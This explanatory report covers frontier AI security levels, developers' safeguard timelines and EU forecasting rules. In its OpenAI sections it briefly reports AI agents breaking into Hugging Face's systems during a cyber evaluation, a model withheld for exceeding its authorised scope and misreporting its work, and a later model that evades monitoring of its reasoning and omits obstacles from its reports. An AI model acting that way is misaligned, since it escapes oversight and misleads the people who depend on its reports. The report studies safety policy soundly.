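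Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief needs only computers to run the model, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND adds that an expert might infer the architecture from the weights. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

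Developers save copies of the weights throughout a training run, and a late copy may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so protection has to be in place before training ends, which can be months before release.

Some protection is needed before training starts, because a rival who learns the developer's methods can train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Methods are also spread across documents, code and people's heads, so a company can't lock them in one place as it can a model's weights.

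### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It then sorted attackers into five groups and described a security level (SL) for stopping each group. Every level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of added protection |
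|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor sign-in, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders | Software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
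| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The same state can be an SL4 or an SL5 attacker, depending on how badly it wants the weights. It might run more than 100 standard operations a year but give only a handful top priority.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows theft. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief can copy them in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If the hardware allows only one megabit per second, copying takes about six months, and the company has a good chance of noticing. The slower connection can still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, which might be enough for a research team but not for a large public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and whether legitimate users could tolerate them.

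RAND's one-year figure covers steps such as moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and watching for malicious insiders. Its five-year figure, offered only as an example, covers developing and installing measures such as isolated networks and specialised hardware. RAND did not estimate a time for each security level. Some of the experts thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Because there is so little agreement on what the work is, nobody can say precisely how long it takes.

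RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next, but a company that must advance several levels within a few years should start the slow items immediately. Suppose the lower levels take two years and the slowest part of SL5 takes five. Working on them in parallel would take five years instead of seven.

### The slowest parts of the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Companies would do the slowest work in advance and postpone the rest, as in the American "3+3" missile defence plan. The task force's plan has the same weakness, because a company that gets less than six months' warning will finish late.

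The task force's first draft standard, from March 2026, covers only the measures that take longest. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

Chips are the clearest case of a delay that money can't remove, because new security features take years to develop and have to be in the design before the manufacturer finalises it. A model's weights should be decrypted only inside the chips that run it, where an attacker who controls the rest of the computer can't read them. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current products. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the computer's main processor for some of this protection.

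Suppose a chip's design is fixed in month 3, the chips reach data centres in month 18, and the next generation follows in month 30. A company that asks for a feature in month 4 instead of month 2 then has to wait until month 30 rather than month 18. It might avoid the wait by running only a small set of carefully checked programs on existing chips, though this would complicate its engineers' work.

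For buildings, the draft adapts US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray radio signals, and double sets of interlocking doors. Money helps more here, because a rich company can hire more builders and work on several sites at once. But engineers should plan the shielding before construction begins, so a company finishing an ordinary data centre today may have to rebuild parts of it.

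Vetting falls somewhere in between. Under the draft, only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. A company can hire more investigators and interview more referees, but it can't buy access to government records. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force, said in the conference talk *Security* that US government clearances were too slow for the AI industry and that much of the industry's technical staff was not American.

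Two security problems still need research. Nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on a model, and experts disagree about whether a company can protect long-distance links between its sites from a determined state. If it can't, staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites. More funding makes a solution more likely but can't guarantee one by a given date.

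### Anthropic's trial of an isolated environment

In February 2026 Anthropic listed several possible ambitious security projects, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles. By April it had chosen two others. One was a way to check that an output came from the right model, which protects against tampering more than theft. The other was a small imitation of a high-security research environment, with isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security. Anthropic wanted to know how much these conditions would slow its researchers.

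The first phase was to produce a list of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by May 15. On May 5, Anthropic moved that deadline to September 30 and said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". That period ends between May 2027 and May 2028, so Anthropic's scepticism is compatible with the task force's target of 2028 or 2029, but it implies that Anthropic did not expect isolation to be ready by early 2027.

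By October 19 Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much productivity they lost. It had looked at the systems that would take longest to change, listed the necessary controls, and begun to install them in its working systems. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but gave no date. It also did not say whether it still doubted that isolated networks were feasible in time.

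Running a finished model in isolation is also easier than doing research there. Researchers change their code constantly, but under the task force's draft they could not write code interactively on any system that holds the weights. They would have to test and sign each program first. Anthropic may learn from its trial how much this hinders research, but its October update included no figure.

### Security in July, automated research from early 2027

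Anthropic's main security goal is to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. It considers automated research plausible from early 2027, so the work is due three to six months later. The plan included this gap, since Anthropic expected to have met most of its roadmap goals by early 2027 but did not single out the broad security improvements for that date. In October it added the physical security of data centres to the security goal and kept the July deadline.

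Anthropic already has its level 3 protections and expected significant progress on the list during 2026, so the weights will not necessarily be unprotected until July. "Plausible" also does not mean probable. If Anthropic, when it set the date, saw a 10 percent chance of a crossing by January 2027 and a 25 percent chance by July, the July date would suit a planner who thinks finishing a month after the crossing is three times as bad as finishing a month before it. But three to one is a low ratio for theft, which can do all its damage in one day. July may instead have been the earliest date the engineers could manage, in which case the work started too late.

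It is also unclear what protection Anthropic will have in July, because the goal does not refer to a RAND level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once research is automated, but does not commit the company to that level on its own. Thiergart and colleagues go further and consider a company close to automating AI research the main case for SL5. They have the better argument if such a company's models become a top-priority target for a state, since SL4 is meant to protect only against a state's standard operations.

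### What other developers disclose

Outsiders know little about which level any company has reached. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed, based on her contacts, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Her guess is now well over a year old.

An undated essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, criticises the public commitments of two other developers. According to the essay, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI promised no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The essay describes earlier policies, and both companies may have improved their security since then, but neither framework has a public timetable for improvements.

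Security staff have good reason to keep some details of their defences from attackers. Anthropic therefore removes parts of its public roadmap, and shows the full version to its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. But a company could let an independent assessor confirm its security level and its next target date without publishing how the defences work. The security chiefs of OpenAI and other companies have contributed to the task force's draft, which suggests that they take the problem seriously but doesn't commit their employers to a date.

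### Do companies need government help, or have they spent too little?

The case for government help with SL5 is strong. RAND wrote that companies would probably need help from the national security community, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop a determined state. Intelligence agencies know how the best attackers work and can test defences with methods that commercial testers lack. IFP proposes a government-led effort over two to three years, including pilot facilities that could protect a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. IFP's proposal comes from people involved in the RAND report, so it is not an independent check on RAND's conclusions.

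The case is weaker below SL5. In 2024 RAND found that leading developers had not fully carried out the measures it called urgent, most of which they could complete within about a year. Keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access requires no new law. Thiergart's estimate a year later suggests that many companies were still working on the basics. According to IFP, companies fall short because each bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and may lose ground to rivals if it alone spends heavily on security.

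Anthropic cited the difficulty of SL5 when it stopped promising to adopt the strongest safeguards on its own. But for automated research it recommends roughly SL4, which Thiergart thinks companies can reach without joint work by industry and government. A better defence of Anthropic's position is that SL4 would slow its researchers while competitors carried on. This supports common rules, but it does not excuse a company that has not finished SL3.

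Government help also takes time to arrange. Better vetting may require new legal powers or classified contracts, and a secure facility needs a feasibility study and a pilot before full construction. A company that wants this help in 2028 should ask for it now and keep working on the measures it can take alone.

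## What do developers do when a threshold may arrive before its safeguards?

If a model may cross a threshold before its safeguards are ready, the developer can apply the protection it has without waiting for proof that the model has crossed the threshold, pause work, release the model to fewer people, or change its own rules. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have done all four since May 2025.

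### Applying safeguards without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 protections before it had established that the model needed them. The threshold for these protections concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below that threshold, though the model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, including acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, evaluated at the same time, improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold.

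None of this showed that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required stronger safeguards for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. A company following this "cannot rule out" standard has to act unless it has good evidence of safety, rather than waiting for evidence of danger as it would under an ordinary tripwire.

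Under the "cannot rule out" standard, a developer judges whether its current model may already have crossed the threshold, rather than forecasting when some model will. The planning rule still applies, but it uses a probability instead of a date. If a missing safeguard is nine times as bad as an unnecessary one, the developer should apply the safeguard once the chance that the model has crossed passes 10 percent. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover almost any model, and Anthropic gave no cutoff probability for Opus 4, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt it took to trigger the safeguards.

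The developer also needs a safeguard to apply. Anthropic had one because it had been testing classifiers since 2024 and decided, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to have them ready for its next leading model. Without that work, the same doubt about Opus 4 would only have been a reason to hold the model back.

Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. In February 2026 it was still improving the protections, and its results in biology were still ambiguous. A developer that adds a safeguard because it is unsure about a model's capabilities should therefore plan for the safeguard to stay. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty made a weak case for action by other companies and governments. Its precaution did not persuade them, though a positive test might have.

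Before releasing Opus 4 under level 3, Anthropic also had to rule out that the model needed level 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had still not publicly defined level 4, despite promising in 2023 to do so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

### Pausing work on Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. On August 6, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated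 test environments and restricted network access.

A planner who started work on safeguards at the first High rating would have had about six months before this warning and about seven before OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Anthropic took at least nine months to get its first classifiers from public testing to deployment.

OpenAI had already paused some work for a separate reason. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release.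 Because the delays that summer had two causes, nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the company would have paused for the Critical threshold alone.

OpenAI reported on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that much of its work on Astra was still paused and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. The new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. The run restarted on August 28.

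By September 1 the evidence was much stronger. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did well on that too, and used two flaws nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. If OpenAI had waited for results like these before restricting its work, a model at the Critical level could have spent most of August in environments not secure enough for it.

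OpenAI decided the safeguards were good enough only 25 days after the warning, but it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitors had to catch the rest, about one in twelve. The pause covered the last stage of the work, and OpenAI itself judged when that stage was complete.

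In late September, OpenAI again withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 instead. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and only recently resumed after cutting off the models' internet access.

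The extra time did not make the new model safer in every respect. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, and more often omits known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI relied partly on that kind of monitoring when it released Astra in September, so a safeguard that helped justify the release may already be weakening. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High level for AI self-improvement.

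### Releasing less of the model, or to fewer people

OpenAI released Astra in stages from September 3. Selected organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions. The ordinary version reviewed code for security problems and fixed them, but refused tasks such as writing a sample attack to prove a flaw was real, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the approach to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model.

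A release like this lets a developer launch with a crude safeguard while it works on a better one. For example, a filter that refuses all requests for attack code is quicker to build than one that can tell a security tester from a criminal. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended, and planned to widen access later.

OpenAI's early restrictions were severe even for people it had vetted. Its access programme, Daybreak, has a tier called Blue for defenders and one called Red for authorised attack testing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how the company's previous generation of models handled advanced cyber requests in testing. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of them and the Blue version 2 percent, so Blue access helped very little with this kind of work. The specialised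 GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95 percent.

Astra followed the same pattern. On November 5, about two months after the main release, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit security flaws, to a first group of selected Red customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them. OpenAI planned to admit all approved Red customers over the following weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

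Limiting access reduces the number of people who can misuse a model and makes it easier to identify them. It does not protect the weights from theft or stop the model from exceeding its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore added monitoring that can halt a task, and warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They are right about any task that an open-weight model can already do, because withholding it hinders only people who follow the rules. The complaint is weaker for tasks that only the newest models can manage. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks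 for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though outsiders have verified little of this. A developer could compare each function it withholds with what the best open-weight model can do, and release the ones that no longer give attackers anything new.

### Changing the commitment

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, removed that language. Existing safeguards stayed in place, but the company no longer promised to hold back a future model until stronger safeguards were ready.

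Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful company might take the lead and build the dangerous model anyway, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. That incentive is strongest when the tests are ambiguous and the decision depends on judgement.

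Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought because it had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

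Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards that the company could weaken if rivals did not match them. Under the new policy, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It is therefore also most likely to delay a model under those conditions. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its remaining unconditional commitments, such as keeping its level 3 protections.

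Under the clear-lead condition, a developer has to delay only if it is clearly ahead, so when two developers are level, neither has to wait. A company following this rule is therefore least likely to delay when the race is closest, which is also when everyone has the least time to prepare.

Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI but gave their own views. At first they disliked the change, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because they had never thought a pause likely, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the public roadmap and the Risk Reports, which cover some internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed.

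Critics reply that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, which makes its new promises harder to trust. Some also dispute the company's account of how conditional the old promise was. Other developers copied Anthropic's policy, and may now drop their own commitments to pause without publishing anything in their place. A pause would also have shown governments that a company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Williams and Freund concede that a report calling the risk unacceptable will not have the same effect if the company that wrote it carries on.

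Critics also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic itself says, the company should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Its chief executive has called for a slowdown, and its roadmap includes a goal on the pace of development, but neither binds anyone yet.

OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 helps settle part of the dispute. It held models back more than once while competing closely with Anthropic, so a developer can delay for weeks without its rivals' agreement. But Anthropic was worried about safeguards that might take years, or that no company could build alone, and OpenAI's delays don't show that a developer could wait that long. Anthropic's argument therefore justifies dropping an open-ended promise to pause better than it justifies dropping every promise. For example, the company could have kept a promise to pause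 for up to three months.

### What each response costs

| Response | Main cost | How long it can last | If rivals continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply safeguards without proof | Computing power, false refusals and repairs | Years, if the safeguards are cheap | Still limits misuse of the developer's own model |
| Pause work | Lost research time and revenue | Weeks in OpenAI's case, with no example of a year | Limits the developer's own risk while rivals catch up |
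| Limit the release | Lost sales and slower work for defenders | Until other models offer the same functions | Loses value as those functions spread |
| Change the commitment | Trust, and more risk from the developer's own models | Indefinitely | Keeps the company competitive but adds no protection |

Precautionary safeguards are the best of these options where a developer has them ready, because the burden is small enough that the developer can keep them whatever its rivals do. A pause can give a developer the last few weeks it needs to finish a safeguard, and a limited release can give it several more months when the risk is misuse by customers. A changed commitment protects no one by itself, so its value depends on whether the company uses its market position to obtain rules that also bind its rivals.

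### Can a developer delay instead of forecasting?

Developers need to forecast when a model will cross a threshold because they have been willing to hold models back for much less time than safeguards take to build. If a company needs 12 months to build a safeguard but will hold a model back for only one month, it has to start building 11 months before the model crosses the threshold.

In the earlier example, the median crossing date is 24 months away and the safeguard takes 12 months. A developer that waits for a positive test before starting the safeguard must hold back its model for a full year. If it starts today, it has about a 19 percent chance of having to hold back the model, and the wait would then average less than five months. A developer that has used a forecast to shorten the delay is more likely to keep a promise to delay.

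Delay helps people outside the company even less. A health agency or software firm has to prepare for the first dangerous model from any developer, and one company's pause may not delay that model's arrival much.

Conditional promises also require a company to forecast its rivals' progress. To decide whether it has a clear lead, Anthropic has to estimate when its rivals will reach the same capability, and it knows far less about their models than about its own. The old escape clause would have required a similar guess about whether a rival was "on track" to pass a threshold. A company that overestimates its rivals, as American planners did during the missile gap, will release a model it could safely have held back.

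## Which rules make developers say when they expect to reach a higher risk tier?

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires a company to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing models. The company must send the estimate to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, but does not have to publish it in full. The regulator can now get these estimates from the companies themselves, while developers can only guess when their rivals will reach a dangerous capability.

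### What the Code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each company that signs its safety chapter to write a safety framework. In the framework, the company divides each serious risk into *systemic risk tiers*, defined levels of risk that it uses to judge whether a model is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached.

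The rule on dates is Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. For each risk with tiers, a company must say when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of times or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts made with other companies. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

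The date is when the company expects to *have* the model, which is also when protection against theft is required. But each company estimates only when it will reach the next risk tier itself, so a company two years behind the leader can correctly give a date two years after the capability first appeared elsewhere.

The Code requires companies to use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. A company with a covered model must therefore give at least four estimates.

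Measure 3.1 is looser. It requires companies to gather information that doesn't depend on any one model, and lists eight methods they might use. One is forecasting general trends, such as the efficiency of algorithms or the use of computing power, data and energy. A company could choose literature reviews and expert interviews instead, though it would struggle to justify a tier date without looking at trends.

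### Who has to answer?

The chapter applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier.

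Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, although the Future of Life Institute (2025) records that Meta has its own framework.

A company that signs the Code can show more simply that it obeys the AI Act, though following the Code is not conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission draws on the Code when judging those other means. Meta, which hasn't signed, can therefore leave out when it expects to reach a higher risk tier, but the AI Office could reasonably ask how it plans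 ahead without those dates.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026, and can demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

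### Does an early date oblige a company to act?

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a company must act if its risks are unacceptable or "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable". Before it proceeds, it has to make sure the risks are and will remain acceptable, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting the model. If a company's own framework gives a 40 percent chance of reaching a higher tier within six months, and the safeguards for that tier do not exist, the company would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee the problem. The Code doesn't define "soon", so the duty is much weaker when the higher tier is two years away, even if the safeguards take two years to build.

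The framework also has to describe, at a high level, the safeguards needed at each tier, but point (2)(c) doesn't require an estimate of how long they take to build. If a company expects to reach the next tier in 12 to 24 months and needs 18 months to improve its security, it may reach that tier before the security is ready. The AI Office will see this only if it asks how long the security work will take. Adding lead times to the estimate would take little extra work, since companies need them for their own planning.

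The estimates can also become outdated. A company must reassess its framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. At the rates METR measured in January 2026, the time horizon of leading models doubles about three or four times a year. The Code lists a likely material change in a model's capabilities as a reason for an earlier review, but the company decides whether one has occurred.

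### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but gives no dates for reaching them. In biology, for example, tier 2 means meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and tier 3 includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI (2026) published the framework for the EU on May 28, and it also serves as the company's framework under California law. The public version is a summary, so the version the AI Office holds may contain estimates of when OpenAI will reach each tier.

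Two gaps would make estimates difficult even there. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and defines no levels for it, so there is no threshold to forecast. In cyber, the top tier describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI used almost the same words in September when it announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. The May scale therefore probably has no cyber tier above Astra's level, and OpenAI needs to define one before it can forecast when a model will reach it.

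| Company | Public statement about a future level | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams | "As soon as early 2027", with no probability |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Upcoming models would reach High in biology | None, though a product followed 29 days later |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | None attached to the tiers |
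| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds just below its critical levels | None for future safeguards |

None of these forecasts gives a probability distribution, or even a range with an earliest and latest date. Anthropic's date is the most useful to an outside planner, but it covers only one kind of capability. OpenAI's statement about biology turned out to be right, but it had no date, so it would have taken years to prove wrong.

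### Earlier promises to forecast

Long before the Code, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, said the company would forecast how risks would develop so that it had lead time for safety and security measures. The planning rule rests on the same reasoning, but OpenAI did not commit to publishing its forecasts. The 2025 version has no timetable for safeguards and doesn't show whether a forecast ever changed when OpenAI started work on them.

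Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, informal forecasts only had to cover the period until the next full round of tests. Staff had to judge whether the model might cross a threshold before then, which is easier than predicting when it will cross. Their answer is also easy to check against the results of the next round. But a company that needs a year to build a safeguard still needs a forecast that looks further ahead.

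Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. The roadmap it added in February 2026 gives dates for its safeguards but doesn't give a probability that a model will need them by then.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but not when they expect to reach a higher risk tier. A company that writes one document for California and the EU, as OpenAI does, therefore has to add these estimates for the EU. A sample framework from METR (2025) marks which passages come from the Code and which from the California law.

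### A forecast that someone could check

An earlier sample from METR (2025), which any developer may copy, has a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" among the steps of risk assessment. A useful entry there would need more than a date. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a developer has reached the second of its three cyber tiers. It could write the following:

- **Event:** we have a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.
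- **Estimate:** 10 percent by the end of June 2027, 25 percent by the end of 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030.
- **Assumptions:** we finish two larger training runs by the end of 2028 and do not deliberately pause.
- **Main uncertainty:** success on our tests may not carry over to well-defended networks.
- **Reason to revise:** the next model solves more than half of a reserved set of attack tasks.
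- **Who decides:** an outside evaluator, using tests that we describe to the AI Office now.

The AI Office could later grade the entry with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred by the date and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose a second developer privately agrees with the first developer's probabilities but reports 2, 8, 25 and 60 percent to avoid attention. The table gives each developer's average score over the four dates.

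| When the crossing happens | Honest forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 2031 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The late forecast scores better if progress happens to be slow, so one crossing can't show that a company is reporting later dates than it expects. Over many forecasts, the honest one scores better. If the first developer's probabilities are right, it should expect an average score of 0.17 and the second 0.21, where lower is better. With four named risks and 5 to 15 companies, the AI Office would have only about 20 to 60 open estimates at a time. Many would stay open for years, and a single advance in methods could settle several at once.

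The Code appears to allow a company to give only a range of dates, such as "between 2027 and 2031," without probabilities. Such a range is harder to grade because it is nearly impossible to get wrong, and it gives planners little to work with. The AI Office could improve the estimates by asking companies how likely they think it is that they will reach the higher tier within the range, and how likely before it.

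The company also has to specify in the entry what counts as crossing a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated a model as having crossed one because they could not rule it out, and Anthropic's evidence on biology was still ambiguous nine months later. Forecasts of the precautionary decision and of a proven capability could therefore be most of a year apart, and a company that did not specify which it was forecasting could claim to have meant whichever turned out better.

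### Pooling the estimates

In March 2026, at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, the signatories considered combining different companies' forecasts into an industry view, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The fourth meeting, on July 17, dealt with other matters, including clauses that let a company proceed because a competitor has released something unsafe, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

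Pooled forecasts would help with those clauses too, because a company that relies on its own guess about a rival has an interest in guessing early. Even a rough industry forecast would give the AI Office something to compare with that guess.

Pooling the dates would also partly address the objection about commercial secrecy. A company's date for the next tier can reveal to competitors when it will finish a training run. The Code already reduces this risk by requiring the AI Office to keep the information confidential and treat plans as subject to change. If the AI Office published only a combined figure, perhaps twice a year, defenders and other governments would get some idea of when companies expect to reach the next tier without seeing any one company's schedule.

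With so few companies, though, an average can help a company infer its rivals' estimates. If five companies report an average chance of 30 percent, a company that reported 10 percent can work out that the other four averaged 35 percent. If only one rival is close to the tier, most of the difference probably comes from that rival. Publishing a median or a rounded range would reveal less.

An average would also be the wrong figure for most outside planners, such as hospitals and software companies, because they need to know when the first developer will cross, which is likely to be sooner than the average developer's date. Suppose three companies each see a 25 percent chance of crossing by the end of 2027, so the average is also 25 percent. The probability that at least one crosses by then is about 58 percent (1 − 0.75³) if their chances are independent, and 25 percent if all three would cross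 together or not at all. The true figure is probably in between, because the companies use similar methods but make separate decisions. A planner who aims for the median date and treats the average as a forecast of the first crossing could be a year late, since each company's own median in the earlier example is the end of 2028. The AI Office should therefore collect the separate distributions and calculate the first crossing from them.

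### Would the dates be honest and comparable?

Companies have several reasons to name late dates. An early date invites questions about unfinished safeguards and, under Measure 4.2, may oblige the company to act. If the company then reaches the tier on the forecast date without the safeguards in place, its own forecast shows that it failed to prepare in time. A company raising money may instead want to name an early date, since investors like to hear that a powerful model is close. These pressures needn't cancel out, because a company can give investors an early date and the AI Office a later one.

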